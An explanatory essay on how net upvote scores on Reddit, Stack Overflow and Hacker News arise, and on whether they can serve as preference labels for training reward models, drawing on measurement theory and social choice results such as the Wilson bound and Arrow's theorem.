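# What a net upvote score measures as a preference signal

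## How a net score is produced and why it is used to train AI

Many websites let readers vote up or down on what other people post. An item's net upvote score, or net score, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. On Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits, every post and comment has an up arrow and a down arrow. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions, works similarly. Hacker News, a technology news site, has a more restricted version.

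Sites use the net score to sort posts, so that readers find the ones earlier readers approved of. AI developers also use it to compare two answers to the same question, recording the higher-scoring answer as the one people prefer. Many thousands of these records can help train a language model to write answers like the preferred ones. The records may be wrong, however, because a score depends on much besides how much people liked the answer.

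### The path of one vote

People have to see an item before they can vote on it. An item's exposure is the number of people who saw it and could have voted on it. Exposure depends on how busy the forum is, when the author posted, and where the site placed the item on the page. An excellent answer at the bottom of a long thread may reach almost nobody.

A person who reads the item then decides whether to vote, and most readers of most items don't. The vote rate is the fraction of people who saw the item who voted it up or down. The approval share is the fraction of those votes that are upvotes. Neither records intensity, meaning how strongly someone likes or dislikes the item. Reddit gives each logged-in user one vote per post (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016), so an upvote from a reader whom an answer saved from an expensive mistake counts the same as one from a reader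 who found it mildly amusing.

The sites also restrict who may vote, and in which direction. Stack Overflow (2025) historically required 15 points of reputation, which users earn mainly through well-received posts, to upvote and 125 to downvote. Users between the two thresholds could upvote but not downvote, which presumably raised approval shares. In late 2025 the site opened voting to all users through "free votes", which require no reputation. Hacker News stories have no down arrows, so a story's points are close to a plain count of upvotes, and a reader who dislikes a story mostly affects its score no differently from one who doesn't vote. Comments do have down arrows, but only for users whose karma (roughly, the upvotes minus the downvotes on their own posts) has passed a threshold, and never on direct replies.

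After each vote, the site updates the total and usually displays it next to the item. Readers who see the total before voting may vote differently because of it, which is called herding. The total also affects the item's ranking. Hacker News, for example, divides a story's points by a power of its age, then adjusts for user flags, moderators' decisions and other factors. Items placed higher on the page get more readers and therefore more votes, and the extra votes due to placement alone are called position bias. Two equally appealing items can end up with increasingly different totals if one happens to get a few votes in its first minutes.

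### Three items with the same score

The arithmetic of a score is short. Multiply exposure by vote rate to get the number of votes. A fraction of those votes equal to the approval share points up, and the rest points down. Subtracting one group from the other leaves:

net score = exposure × vote rate × (2 × approval share − 1)

This is an identity, true of every item by definition, and it requires no theory of why people vote. (Reddit adds 1 for the author's own vote. That hardly matters for an item at 40, but a comment that one other person liked shows a score of 2.) Here are three invented items that all reach +40:

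| Item | Exposure | Vote rate | Approval share | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Net score per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 120 | 80 | +40 | 0.004 |
| B | 500 | 10% | 90% | 45 | 5 | +40 | 0.08 |
| C | 1,000 | 4% | 100% | 40 | 0 | +40 | 0.04 |

Item A might be a contentious remark in a very busy thread. Many people saw it, few voted, and those who did were split. Item B reached a small audience that reacted strongly and mostly favorably. Nobody downvoted item C, but 96% of the people who saw it didn't vote.

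A, B and C have the same net score, but which one people seem to like best depends on how the same votes are counted. Upvotes alone put A first, with nearly three times as many as either of the others. Approval share puts C first. Net score divided by exposure, shown in the last column, puts B first, at twenty times the figure for A.

One way to break the tie is to scale each score to 1,000 viewers, which would give A 4, B 80 and C 40. This assumes that B's additional viewers would behave like the first 500, which is doubtful if those 500 were specialists who had gone looking for the subject. It also assumes that the 9,000 people removed from A's audience were no different from those who remain.

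Exposure and approval share affect the score differently. Doubling the exposure doubles the score, whether it is positive or negative, so a larger audience pushes an unpopular item further down. If voters split evenly, the score is zero however many people voted. A rise in approval share from 60% to 70% doubles the score, because the bracketed term goes from 0.2 to 0.4, while a rise from 90% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. A comment with a score of 80 could have had twice the audience of a comment with a score of 40, or only modestly higher approval.

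### What the platforms publish

Outsiders can rarely separate the factors behind a net score, nearly always because they don't know how many people saw the item. Greg Stoddard faced this problem in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), when he estimated the quality of articles from their votes on Reddit and Hacker News. For an article with 5 votes, he wrote, "we don't know if 5 or 500 users viewed that article". He added that even a count of visits to the page wouldn't show how many people viewed each article, since articles at the top may get far more views than those at the bottom.

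Reddit gives view counts to authors. Its dashboard for people who post includes total views and upvote rate, as Social Media Today reported, and Engadget's *Reddit adds analytics and drafts for comments* describes a similar feature that shows users the views and the ratio of upvotes to downvotes on their comments. Other people get less information. In data that researchers have collected from Reddit, a post comes with its net score and its approval share, which are enough to estimate how many people voted. For example, a score of 40 at 60% approval means 200 votes. A comment comes with only its net score, which is a problem for AI training because the answers to a question on Reddit are comments.

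Reddit has also altered the upvote and downvote counts it displays, a practice called vote fuzzing, so that people running automated voting accounts could not tell whether their votes still registered. Fuzzing can distort the approval share even when it leaves the net score intact. Suppose a post has 1,000 real upvotes and 100 real downvotes, an approval share of 91%, and the site adds 4,000 false votes to each side. The net score is still 900, but the approval share now appears to be 55%. The Daily Dot quoted Chad Birch, a Reddit employee, as saying that posts near the top of the front page seemed to drift towards "55 percent like it", which made the site look far more negative than it was. Reddit then removed the separate counts from posts and comments, and gave posts a percentage instead.

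Reddit has also adjusted net scores themselves. The Verge (2016) reported that the site was dropping "outdated, unnecessary" rules that had masked post scores and was recalculating the totals of older posts, many of which would rise. Reddit kept some slight fuzzing. An old post's score could therefore differ between data downloaded before and after the change, even if the post had received no new votes.

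Stack Overflow is more open. Users with enough reputation can see a post's upvotes and downvotes separately, and the company has long released its data to the public. The June 2022 copy that the database consultant Brent Ozar distributed in *Download the Current Stack Overflow Database for Free (2022-06)* (2022) had 230 million rows in its votes table. The public data also include a view count for posts, as the sample queries in MotherDuck's *StackOverflow Data* show. But a question and its answers share a page, so a page view does not reveal which answers the visitor read.

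The documentation for Hacker News's public data feed describes a score for each story but no field for views. Its sample comment has no score. The feed gives the order in which the site displays the comments under a story, so an outsider can see that one comment ranks above another, but not how many votes separate them or whether votes were the reason. The site's FAQ says that nobody can derive rank from votes and time alone, and that anti-abuse software drops some votes.

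### Reward models and preference pairs

The use of net scores in AI comes from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model can produce many responses to one prompt, and its developers want it to produce the kind people would choose. Nobody can write down a formula for what people would choose, so developers collect examples of people's choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

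The examples are called preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that people preferred. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about the method, that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some developers ask annotators for more than a choice, for instance a rating on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Even then, Lambert writes, developers reduce the answer to a binary label before they train the reward model, so they also lose the strength of the preference.

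Pairs contain choices and a reward model produces numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, by 2 about 88%, and by 3 about 95%. Training infers the rewards from the recorded labels. The reward model starts by assigning more or less arbitrary rewards. For each pair, the training program computes the probability of the recorded label under the model's current rewards and adjusts the model to raise it. Over many pairs, responses that tend to win end up with high rewards.

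The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. Since each response gets one number, the rewards always put responses in a single order. If A's reward is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the predicted chance that A beats C is about 88%. A reward model of this kind cannot represent a crowd that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Why developers turn to votes

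Paid comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Little of this data becomes public, and as of 2026, he writes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

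Votes already exist in enormous numbers and cost developers almost nothing. A single Reddit thread can also produce many comparisons, because 50 comments form 1,225 possible pairs and a program can automatically label any pair whose scores differ. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, was built roughly this way. Voters also have some advantages over hired annotators, since they chose to read about the subject, whether cooking or tax law, and some know it well.

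Votes also have drawbacks as training data, since Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and Reddit comments are written by people. A more basic problem is that voters don't have to compare responses. An annotator sees both and has to choose one, so exposure is equal, the vote rate is 100%, and only the direction of the choice can vary. On a website, one person may upvote A without scrolling to B, and another may read both and vote on neither. The developer then compares the totals as if everyone had compared the responses.

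The three items at +40 produce no preference label because their scores are tied. If one more person upvotes item A, its score becomes 41 and it is labeled as preferred to both B and C, even though two-fifths of A's voters downvoted it and its net score per view is still about a twentieth of B's.

Stoddard defines an article's quality as the score it would have received if the site had shown every article to the same number of randomly chosen users, without displaying current scores or comment counts. This equal-exposure score is a standard for judging real scores, because it removes the effects of position bias, herding and differences in audience size. However, it still mixes vote rate with approval share and does not measure intensity, so B would beat C even though no voter disliked C. Stoddard considers the definition reasonable but does not think it suits every kind of article.

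We first need evidence on how far scores on real platforms depart from equal-exposure scores, and whether anyone can correct them using what the platforms publish. Correcting for exposure would still leave open whether the equal-exposure score, or any other way of counting a crowd's votes, amounts to a coherent preference that a reward model can represent with one number per response.

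## Measurement theory: what can be read from a net score

Some limits on what a net score can show follow from logic, whatever the data from real platforms. Measurement theory covers when numbers can represent features of the world and which calculations with them make sense. Part of it grew out of a dispute about whether psychologists could measure sensations such as loudness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, recalled that a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated this for seven years and ended in disagreement. He thought the members really disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed to use the word broadly, for any assignment of numbers to things according to a rule, and then to ask what kind of scale each rule produces.

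### Which statements survive a change of scale

Stevens classified scales by their permissible transformations, the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Mineralogists rate hardness from 1 to 10, and they could replace those numbers with any others that increase in the same order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. It permits multiplying by one constant and adding another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length in meters, has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a constant, as in converting meters to feet.

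In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) define a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Suppose the temperature reached 100°F yesterday and 110°F today. Today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit but 1.15 times in Celsius, so the statement that today was 1.10 times as hot is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences are meaningful. If the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the rise from 60 to 79 is 0.95 times the rise from 79 to 99, and converting to Celsius doesn't change that.

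Which transformations are permissible depends on what the numbers represent. In the representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in 1971, a scale assigns numbers to objects so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the objects. It remains the most influential mathematical theory of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes name two basic problems: showing that such an assignment exists, and finding which others would work equally well. For length, the longer of two rods sticks out when they are side by side, and laying rods end to end corresponds to adding their lengths. For preference, the numbers have to mirror which items people prefer to which others, and somebody has to observe those preferences.

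A net score is unproblematic as a count of votes. Stevens put counting among the ratio scales, and Luce and Suppes call it an absolute scale because there is no unit to choose. "This comment has twice the net score of that one" is therefore true or false as a statement about votes. It becomes problematic when someone reads it as a statement about preference.

In the most favorable case, every item had the same exposure and the higher score always belongs to the item people prefer. Even then, the scores form only an ordinal scale of preference, so any numbers in the same order would represent those preferences equally well. Cubing the scores, for example, keeps their order, even when some are negative. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 become 1,000, 8,000 and 27,000. The second score was twice the first and is now eight times as large, and the two equal gaps of 10 points have become gaps of 7,000 and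 19,000. The scores can therefore show which of two items people prefer, but not how many times as much they prefer it or by how many points.

A net score of zero is ambiguous, because an unread comment and a bitterly disputed one can both have it. Reddit also changes the ratios between scores by adding 1 for the author's own vote. If one other person upvotes one comment and three upvote another, the displayed scores are 2 and 4, so a threefold difference looks twofold.

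Averages have the same weakness. If one author's comments score 1 and 100 and another's both score 40, the first author has the higher average, 50.5 to 40. Taking logarithms to base 10 preserves the order of the individual scores, but the averages become 1.0 and 1.6, so the second author now ranks higher. Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data was improper, but observed that it often led to fruitful results. A developer might likewise find it useful to keep only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, since a large gap is less likely to result from a few chance votes. That would be a reason to trust the direction of the label, but not to infer that people's preference is strong.

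Differences between rewards are meaningful if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices. Suppes and Zinnes show that it fits when the odds that people choose A over C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. Under the logistic formula, the only permissible transformation is then adding a constant to every reward, so "A's reward is 1 higher than B's" is a meaningful statement about how often people choose A over B. (Other formulas represent the same choices on ratio or interval scales, and Suppes and Zinnes think computational convenience is the only basis for choosing among the formulas.) A gap of 10 in net score, however, does not correspond to any particular frequency of choice. Preference pairs keep only the order of the scores, which is all an ordinal scale supports.

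### What one number leaves open

Even the order depends on equal exposure, which real items don't have. By the formula in the previous section, a net score is the product of exposure, vote rate and a term that depends on approval share, which gives one equation with three unknowns. Statisticians call such unknowns non-identifiable because different values would have produced exactly the same data, so the true values can't be determined from the data. Items A, B and C, all at +40, are an example. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because every new item adds three more unknowns.

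Leaving aside fuzzing and the author's own vote, a positive score means that most people who voted on the item upvoted it, and a score of 40 means that at least 40 people saw the item and upvoted it.

Dividing the score by (2 × approval share − 1) gives the total number of votes, except at 50% approval, where the score and the divisor are both zero. Near 50%, a small rounding error in the approval share changes the result a lot. If a site rounds to whole percentages, a post with a score of 40 and a displayed approval share of 51% could have from about 1,300 to 4,000 votes. With the same score and a displayed share of 90%, it would have about 50.

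Separate upvote and downvote counts avoid the rounding problem, and together with the item's exposure they determine all three factors. An analyst who had them would know how an item got its score, but not what score it would have had under equal exposure. Estimating that also requires a record of the item's position and displayed score each time someone saw it, some information about the viewers, and ideally some random variation in placement. The analyst also couldn't tell from any log of votes why the other viewers didn't vote. Some had no opinion, some had a mild one, and some scrolled past without reading, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask them.

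### Three formulas on three items

Where sites know the upvotes and downvotes, they can combine them in other ways than subtraction. Here are three common formulas applied to three invented items:

| Votes | Net score | Approval share | Wilson lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 up, 0 down | 10 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 60 up, 40 down | 20 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 3 up, 0 down | 3 | 100% | 0.44 |

Net score ranks the 60–40 item first, then 10–0, then 3–0. Approval share ties 10–0 and 3–0 and puts 60–40 below them. The Wilson bound ranks 10–0 first, then 60–40, then 3–0.

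Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, popularized the Wilson bound among web programmers. He called two simpler formulas, net score and approval share, wrong. Net score ranks an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes above one with 600 and 400, although the second has a higher approval share (60% against 55%). Approval share ranks an item with 2 upvotes and no downvotes above one with 100 upvotes and 1 downvote, although two votes are very little evidence.

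The Wilson bound treats the people who voted as a random sample from a larger population, and gives a cautious estimate of the approval share in that population. Let p be the approval share among n votes. If the population's true share were q, then p would typically differ from q by about √(q(1 − q)/n), the standard error. The bound is the value of q that lies exactly 1.96 standard errors below p. Solving for q, with z = 1.96, gives:

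lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The bound is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is why the formula uses 1.96. When an item has no downvotes, the formula simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). Three upvotes give 3/6.84, or 0.44. A fourth would raise the bound to 0.51, just above that of the 60–40 item.

Reddit adopted this method in 2009 for the comment order it calls "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation for Reddit, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote might rank above one with 40 and 20. The first comment has a higher bound (0.62 versus 0.54) but a lower net score (9 versus 20). Stack Overflow sorted answers by net score by default.

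The Wilson bound corrects for the uncertainty that comes from having few votes. It doesn't correct for who saw the item or who chose to vote, because exposure isn't in the formula. Item C from the previous section, with 40 upvotes and no downvotes, has a bound of 0.91 whether 1,000 people saw it or 100,000. The bound for item B, with 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, is 0.79, so C ranks above B even though B has twice the net score per view. If people who dislike an item tend to leave without voting, the voters aren't a random sample of its viewers. More votes from the same kind of voter would make the estimate more precise but no closer to what viewers in general think.

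Exposure also affects the bound indirectly, through the number of votes. Ten unanimous upvotes give a bound of 0.72, and a hundred give 0.96. Of two comments that readers like equally, the one that more people have seen will usually rank higher, although its advantage is much smaller than it would be by net score. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) complains about the result: the earliest comments still tended to end up on top, the problem that the "best" order was meant to solve.

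Miller suggested that upvotes per page view might be more useful for a "top rated" list. He argued that many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it, so a view without a rating is informative. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* wanted to estimate how many people had actually read each item from the size of their monitors and how far they had scrolled.

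### Strength of feeling and the cost of voting

If declining to vote is informative, votes might tell us something about the intensity of preferences. A single vote doesn't record how strongly the voter feels, but people who care more may be more likely to vote. How much we can infer from this depends on how much time and effort voting takes, including logging in.

Let a person's utility for an item be positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it, with its size as the intensity. Suppose first that voting takes everyone the same effort, so everyone has the same threshold for voting. People upvote if their utility is above the threshold, downvote if it is below minus the threshold, and otherwise don't vote. The net score then doesn't show how far a voter's intensity exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a person whose utility is 1.1 and a person whose utility is 50 each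 add one upvote, while a thousand people at 0.9 add nothing.

Now suppose that costs vary between people. Each person's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum M, it has nothing to do with how they feel about the item, and nobody's feeling is stronger than M. A person with utility u votes when their cost is less than the size of u, which happens with probability |u|/M. The vote is +1 if u is positive and −1 if it is negative, so on average this person contributes u/M to the score. Averaging over everyone who saw the item gives:

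expected net score per view = mean utility / M

Under these assumptions, the net score per view measures average intensity even though every vote counts the same, because someone who cares six times as much is six times as likely to vote. The score is on a ratio scale, since M is an unknown but constant unit and zero means likes and dislikes balance. So if one item has twice the net score per view of another, its mean utility is about twice as high, provided enough people saw both.

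For example, let 100 people see an item. Eighty like it mildly, with a utility of 1, and twenty strongly dislike it, with a utility of −6. Total utility is 80 − 120 = −40, or −0.4 per person. The score depends heavily on the cost of voting:

| Cost of voting | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| 2 for everyone | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 7 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
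| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 8 expected | 12 expected | −4 expected |

The last row agrees with the formula, since −0.4/10 is −0.04 per view, or −4 for 100 viewers. But −4 is only an average, and with so few voters the score would be positive roughly one time in ten.

A fixed cost of 2 also gives the right sign here, because people who barely care don't vote. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010) make the general argument in *The Benefits of Costly Voting*. When voting is free, everyone votes and all values count equally, whereas a cost leaves the decision to people who care enough to vote anyway. They find that this can raise welfare if enough people have weak preferences and the average value is high enough. But a fixed cost can only separate people whose values are above it from people whose values are below it, while evenly spread costs let the score reflect every difference in how much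 people care.

The formula holds only if the effort of voting is evenly spread across people, and online it probably clusters at a few levels. A logged-in user can upvote with one click, while a visitor without an account has to create one first. If voting takes almost no effort for the first group and too much for the second, the score is roughly a head count of logged-in users. Upvotes and downvotes must also take the same effort, but for years a Stack Overflow user with 50 points of reputation could cast only upvotes. In the example, if the twenty people who dislike the item couldn't downvote, the expected score would be +8 instead of −4.

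The effort of voting also has to be unrelated to how strongly people feel. Heavy users of a bicycle forum can vote easily because they are already logged in, and they are also the people most likely to have strong opinions about bicycles. Their votes would count for more than the strength of their opinions warrants. The opposite can also happen, since a beginner who is deeply grateful for an answer may not have an account.

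The upper limit on feelings is a problem because M is the effort that voting takes for the most reluctant potential voter. If that is only a few seconds' effort, many people will care about a good answer more than enough to vote. They all vote, and differences in how strongly they feel disappear from the score, just as they do when the effort is fixed. Making voting harder would raise M and restore the differences, but it would also reduce the number of votes and make each score noisier.

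The derivation also assumes that a vote expresses how the person feels about the item. But some people vote to push a comment up the page or to punish its author, and herding leads people to follow earlier votes instead of their own opinion. M must also be the same for every item for scores to be comparable. A long technical answer takes more effort to judge than a joke, so at equal utility it may get fewer votes. The derivation applies only to the net score *per view*, which outsiders can rarely calculate.

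*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) studies a similar mechanism in elections. It gives conditions under which a large election by simple majority almost certainly picks the candidate who produces the greater total utility, when voting takes time or effort. In an example from a 2012 draft, 90% of people favor A, but the other 10% care more than nine times as much about B. B wins because B's supporters turn out at a high enough rate to outvote the rest.

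Voters in this model care about changing the outcome, so they compare their cost of voting with their intensity multiplied by the chance that their single vote will be decisive. That chance is always higher on the side that is behind, which gives its supporters an extra reason to turn out. But when costs are evenly spread, this effect never puts the side with less total utility ahead in expected votes. If that side were ahead, the other side would have both more total utility and a higher chance per vote of being decisive, so it would cast more votes, which is a contradiction.

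In a large election, the effort of voting needn't be evenly spread. The chance of casting the deciding vote falls towards zero, so only people who find voting very little effort vote, and most distributions of effort are nearly flat over a short enough range near zero. A low vote rate online doesn't establish the same thing. It could mean that most people's feelings are weak compared with the effort of voting, but a site where 2% of viewers have accounts and vote on everything would also have a 2% vote rate, and its scores would contain no information about intensity.

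The result for elections is also weaker in a way that matters for preference pairs. It concerns only which side gets more votes, and the size of the margin depends on the chances of being decisive as well as on utility. Applied to a website, it would support reading the sign of an item's net score as the sign of its total utility, but it wouldn't support comparing the scores of two items, which a developer does to label a pair. Besides, a reader who upvotes a comment usually isn't deciding anything. Krishna and Morgan also say in their published abstract that outcomes other than the one with the greatest total utility are possible when their conditions fail.

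### Telling preference from attention

Whether a net score measures preference is an empirical question. Psychologists say a measure has construct validity when there is good evidence that it tracks the intended concept rather than something correlated with it. For net scores, the obvious alternative explanation is attention, since scores could be consistent and predictable while mostly reflecting traffic.

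One way to test what votes measure is to compare them with judgments that people make independently of the votes. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) made this comparison as part of a study of comments on four news sites. Hired workers read the text of 171 comments without any information about who wrote them. Ten workers labeled each comment good or bad, where "good" meant that a user would want to read it or that it contributed to the discussion. The share of "good" labels accounted for only 12% of the variation in the comments' approval shares (a correlation of about 0.35).

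Cheng and colleagues took the weak agreement as a sign that voters were also responding to something other than the text, such as the author's reputation. The agreement may also have been weak because the workers were outsiders who read each comment in isolation, or because regular readers of a gaming or politics site want different things. The comparison used approval share, which the researchers preferred after a survey of how people perceive votes. Approval share already removes much of the effect of exposure, so net scores might agree with the workers' judgments even less.

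They also trained a simple model to predict approval share from the words in a comment. Its predictions matched the workers' labels better than the actual approval shares did, accounting for 25% of the variation, even though it had learned only from votes on other comments. Presumably some of the error in each comment's votes was unrelated to its wording and largely canceled out over many comments. That is mildly encouraging for reward models, which also learn from very large numbers of votes. But errors that are correlated with wording wouldn't cancel out. If people who post early also tend to write short jokes, a model trained on net scores could learn to favor short jokes because more people saw them.

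Agreement alone can't show that a score measures preference rather than attention, since good comments may attract more readers as well as more votes. A measure of preference should also change little when only attention changes. If a site showed the same comment at the top of the page to some readers and at the bottom to others, its net score would differ between the groups, but a valid measure of preference would be nearly the same for both. The converse test is to hold placement and audience fixed, change the comment, for instance by introducing an error into a correct answer, and see whether the measure falls.

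The most informative preference pairs are those in which the answer that got more attention is probably not the one readers prefer. Suppose an early answer has a score of 60 after 5,000 views, and a later answer to the same question has a score of 12 after 300. The early answer has the higher net score, but the later one has the higher net score per view, 0.04 compared with 0.012. A researcher could show both answers to new readers from the same forum, in random order and with the scores hidden, and ask which they prefer. If most readers chose the later answer in many such pairs, the labels from net scores would be recording attention rather than preference.

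## Social choice theory: the net score as a voting rule

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. In its terms, the answers on a page are candidates, the readers are voters, and the net score is a method of counting ballots called approval-disapproval voting. Each voter marks every candidate +1 (approve), −1 (disapprove) or 0, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

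*Dis&approval voting* (Alcantud and Laruelle, 2016) identifies a set of principles that only this rule satisfies, so anyone who counts the same votes differently has to give up at least one of them. The paper is mainly about elections, but it mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer site, to illustrate how easy such ballots are to collect.

### Three axioms and a proof

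Alcantud and Laruelle record only how many voters cast each kind of ballot, so no rule in their framework can favor one voter over another. Given that, approval-disapproval voting is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the winners are the candidates that voter approves. If the voter approves nobody, the candidates marked 0 win, and if the voter disapproves of everybody, all the candidates tie.
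- Consistency: if two separate groups vote and some candidates win in both, exactly those candidates win when the groups pool their ballots.
- Compensation: if every candidate has as many approvals as disapprovals, all the candidates tie.

Net scores satisfy all three axioms. To show that no other rule does, the proof changes the ballots in ways that cannot affect the winners under any rule satisfying the axioms, until the result is obvious. In an example with six voters and two candidates, x has 1 approval and 5 neutral marks, while y has 3 approvals and 3 disapprovals.

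| Step | Candidate x | Candidate y |
|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | 1 for, 0 against, 5 neutral | 3 for, 3 against |
| Duplicate every ballot | 2 for, 0 against, 10 neutral | 6 for, 6 against |
| Replace each pair of neutral marks with one approval and one disapproval | 7 for, 5 against | 6 for, 6 against |
| Remove five ballots that disapprove of both | 7 for, 0 against | 6 for, 1 against |

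Duplication is harmless by consistency, since two identical groups have the same winners.

The next step relies on the fact that the winners depend only on each candidate's totals, not on how the marks are combined on individual ballots. To see why, suppose two sets of ballots, A and B, give every candidate the same totals. Let R be the reverse of A, with every approval turned into a disapproval and vice versa. Adding R to either set gives each candidate as many approvals as disapprovals, so by compensation everyone ties. Now consider the pool of A, B and R. Since everyone ties in B and R combined, consistency implies that the pool has the same winners as A. Since everyone also ties in A and R combined, the pool has the same winners as B. A and B must therefore have the same winners. By similar reasoning, replacing two neutral marks with an approval and a disapproval doesn't change the winners.

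In the last step, a ballot that disapproves of every candidate produces a tie by faithfulness, so removing it doesn't change the result. The seven remaining voters all approve x, and one of them disapproves of y. Each voter alone would elect the candidates they approve, and only x is approved by all seven, so x wins by consistency. In the original ballots, x had the higher net score, +1 against 0. The same steps work for any number of candidates.

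Compensation is the most debatable of the axioms. Alcantud and Laruelle compare their rule with one that counts each approval twice, making a candidate's total 2 × approvals − disapprovals. This second rule satisfies faithfulness, consistency and a weaker form of compensation, in which candidates tie if they all have the same number of approvals as each other and the same number of disapprovals. Yet on the original six ballots it elects y, by 3 to 2. Applied to items A, B and C from the first section, which all had a net score of +40, it gives 160, 85 and 80, so the contentious item A wins easily.

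Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether one downvote should cancel exactly one upvote. The answer doesn't follow from logic and may differ between sites. Stack Overflow's reputation thresholds, for example, long restricted downvoting to a smaller and more experienced group, and someone could reasonably want its downvotes to count for more.

Compensation and consistency together imply that two voters with exactly opposite opinions can both abstain without affecting the result. Members of the UK Parliament sometimes agree to do this, which is called pairing. The Wilson bound violates compensation, because it gives an item with 3 upvotes and 3 downvotes a value of 0.19 and an item with 300 of each a value of 0.46.

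Downvotes also give each voter more power over a close result. If x leads y by 1, a single reader who downvotes x and upvotes y puts y ahead by 1, which would reverse the label on a preference pair. With upvotes alone, the reader could only produce a tie. Ceron and Gonzalez prove in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* that a rule must reduce every ballot to a list of endorsed candidates if it satisfies consistency, treats candidates and voters equally, and never lets one additional voter replace all the previous winners. A rule that uses more than two grades but meets the first two conditions can therefore let one additional voter replace all the previous winners.

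### Why the totals cannot cycle

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which a reward model cannot represent. Suppose three readers rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Net scores avoid the problem because they are numbers, so if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is higher than C's. Suppose each of the three readers upvotes their first choice, downvotes their last and doesn't vote on the other. All three answers then tie at 0. The majority preferences on these ballots still form a cycle, but the net score adds up the votes on each answer and doesn't compare answers in pairs.

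This seems to conflict with a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered methods that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. He proved that no such method can work for every combination of rankings and also meet three conditions: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group; no single voter dictates the result; and the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

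If every voter sorts candidates into only two grades and is indifferent within each, ranking candidates by approvals meets all of Arrow's conditions, as Maniquet and Mongin (2014) prove in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*. A voter who approves both x and y, or neither, has no preference between them. So x has more approvals than y exactly when more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. Majority preferences cannot cycle, because they follow the order of the approval totals.

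Maniquet and Mongin also prove that the impossibility returns if the group's verdict may have only two classes, so every such method other than dictatorship violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. For example, suppose a developer labels the answers with the most approvals "good" and all others "bad". One voter approves only x and another approves only z, so x and z are good and y is bad. If the first voter comes to approve z as well, z alone has the most approvals, and x falls into the bad class with y, even though neither voter has changed their opinion of x compared with y.

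On sites with downvotes, each reader can give an item one of three grades (upvote, no vote or downvote), so the item with the higher net score may not be the one most voters prefer. Suppose five readers see both x and y. Three upvote x and don't vote on y, and two downvote x and upvote y. Three of the five prefer x, but y has the higher net score, +2 against +1. A developer using net scores would record y as the preferred answer, although most of these readers would choose x if they had to pick one as annotators. With only two items, x also has the higher Borda score, which is the probability that a random voter prefers an item to a randomly drawn alternative.

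Now suppose the two readers who dislike x don't bother to downvote it. x's score rises to +3, while y's stays at +2. Every reader still prefers the same answer as before, but the two answers have switched places in the ranking, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, thinks the condition is too strict, partly because it makes a voting rule insensitive to the intensity of preferences. A reader who downvotes x may well dislike it more than one who doesn't bother to, but under Arrow's condition the group's ranking can't reflect that difference.

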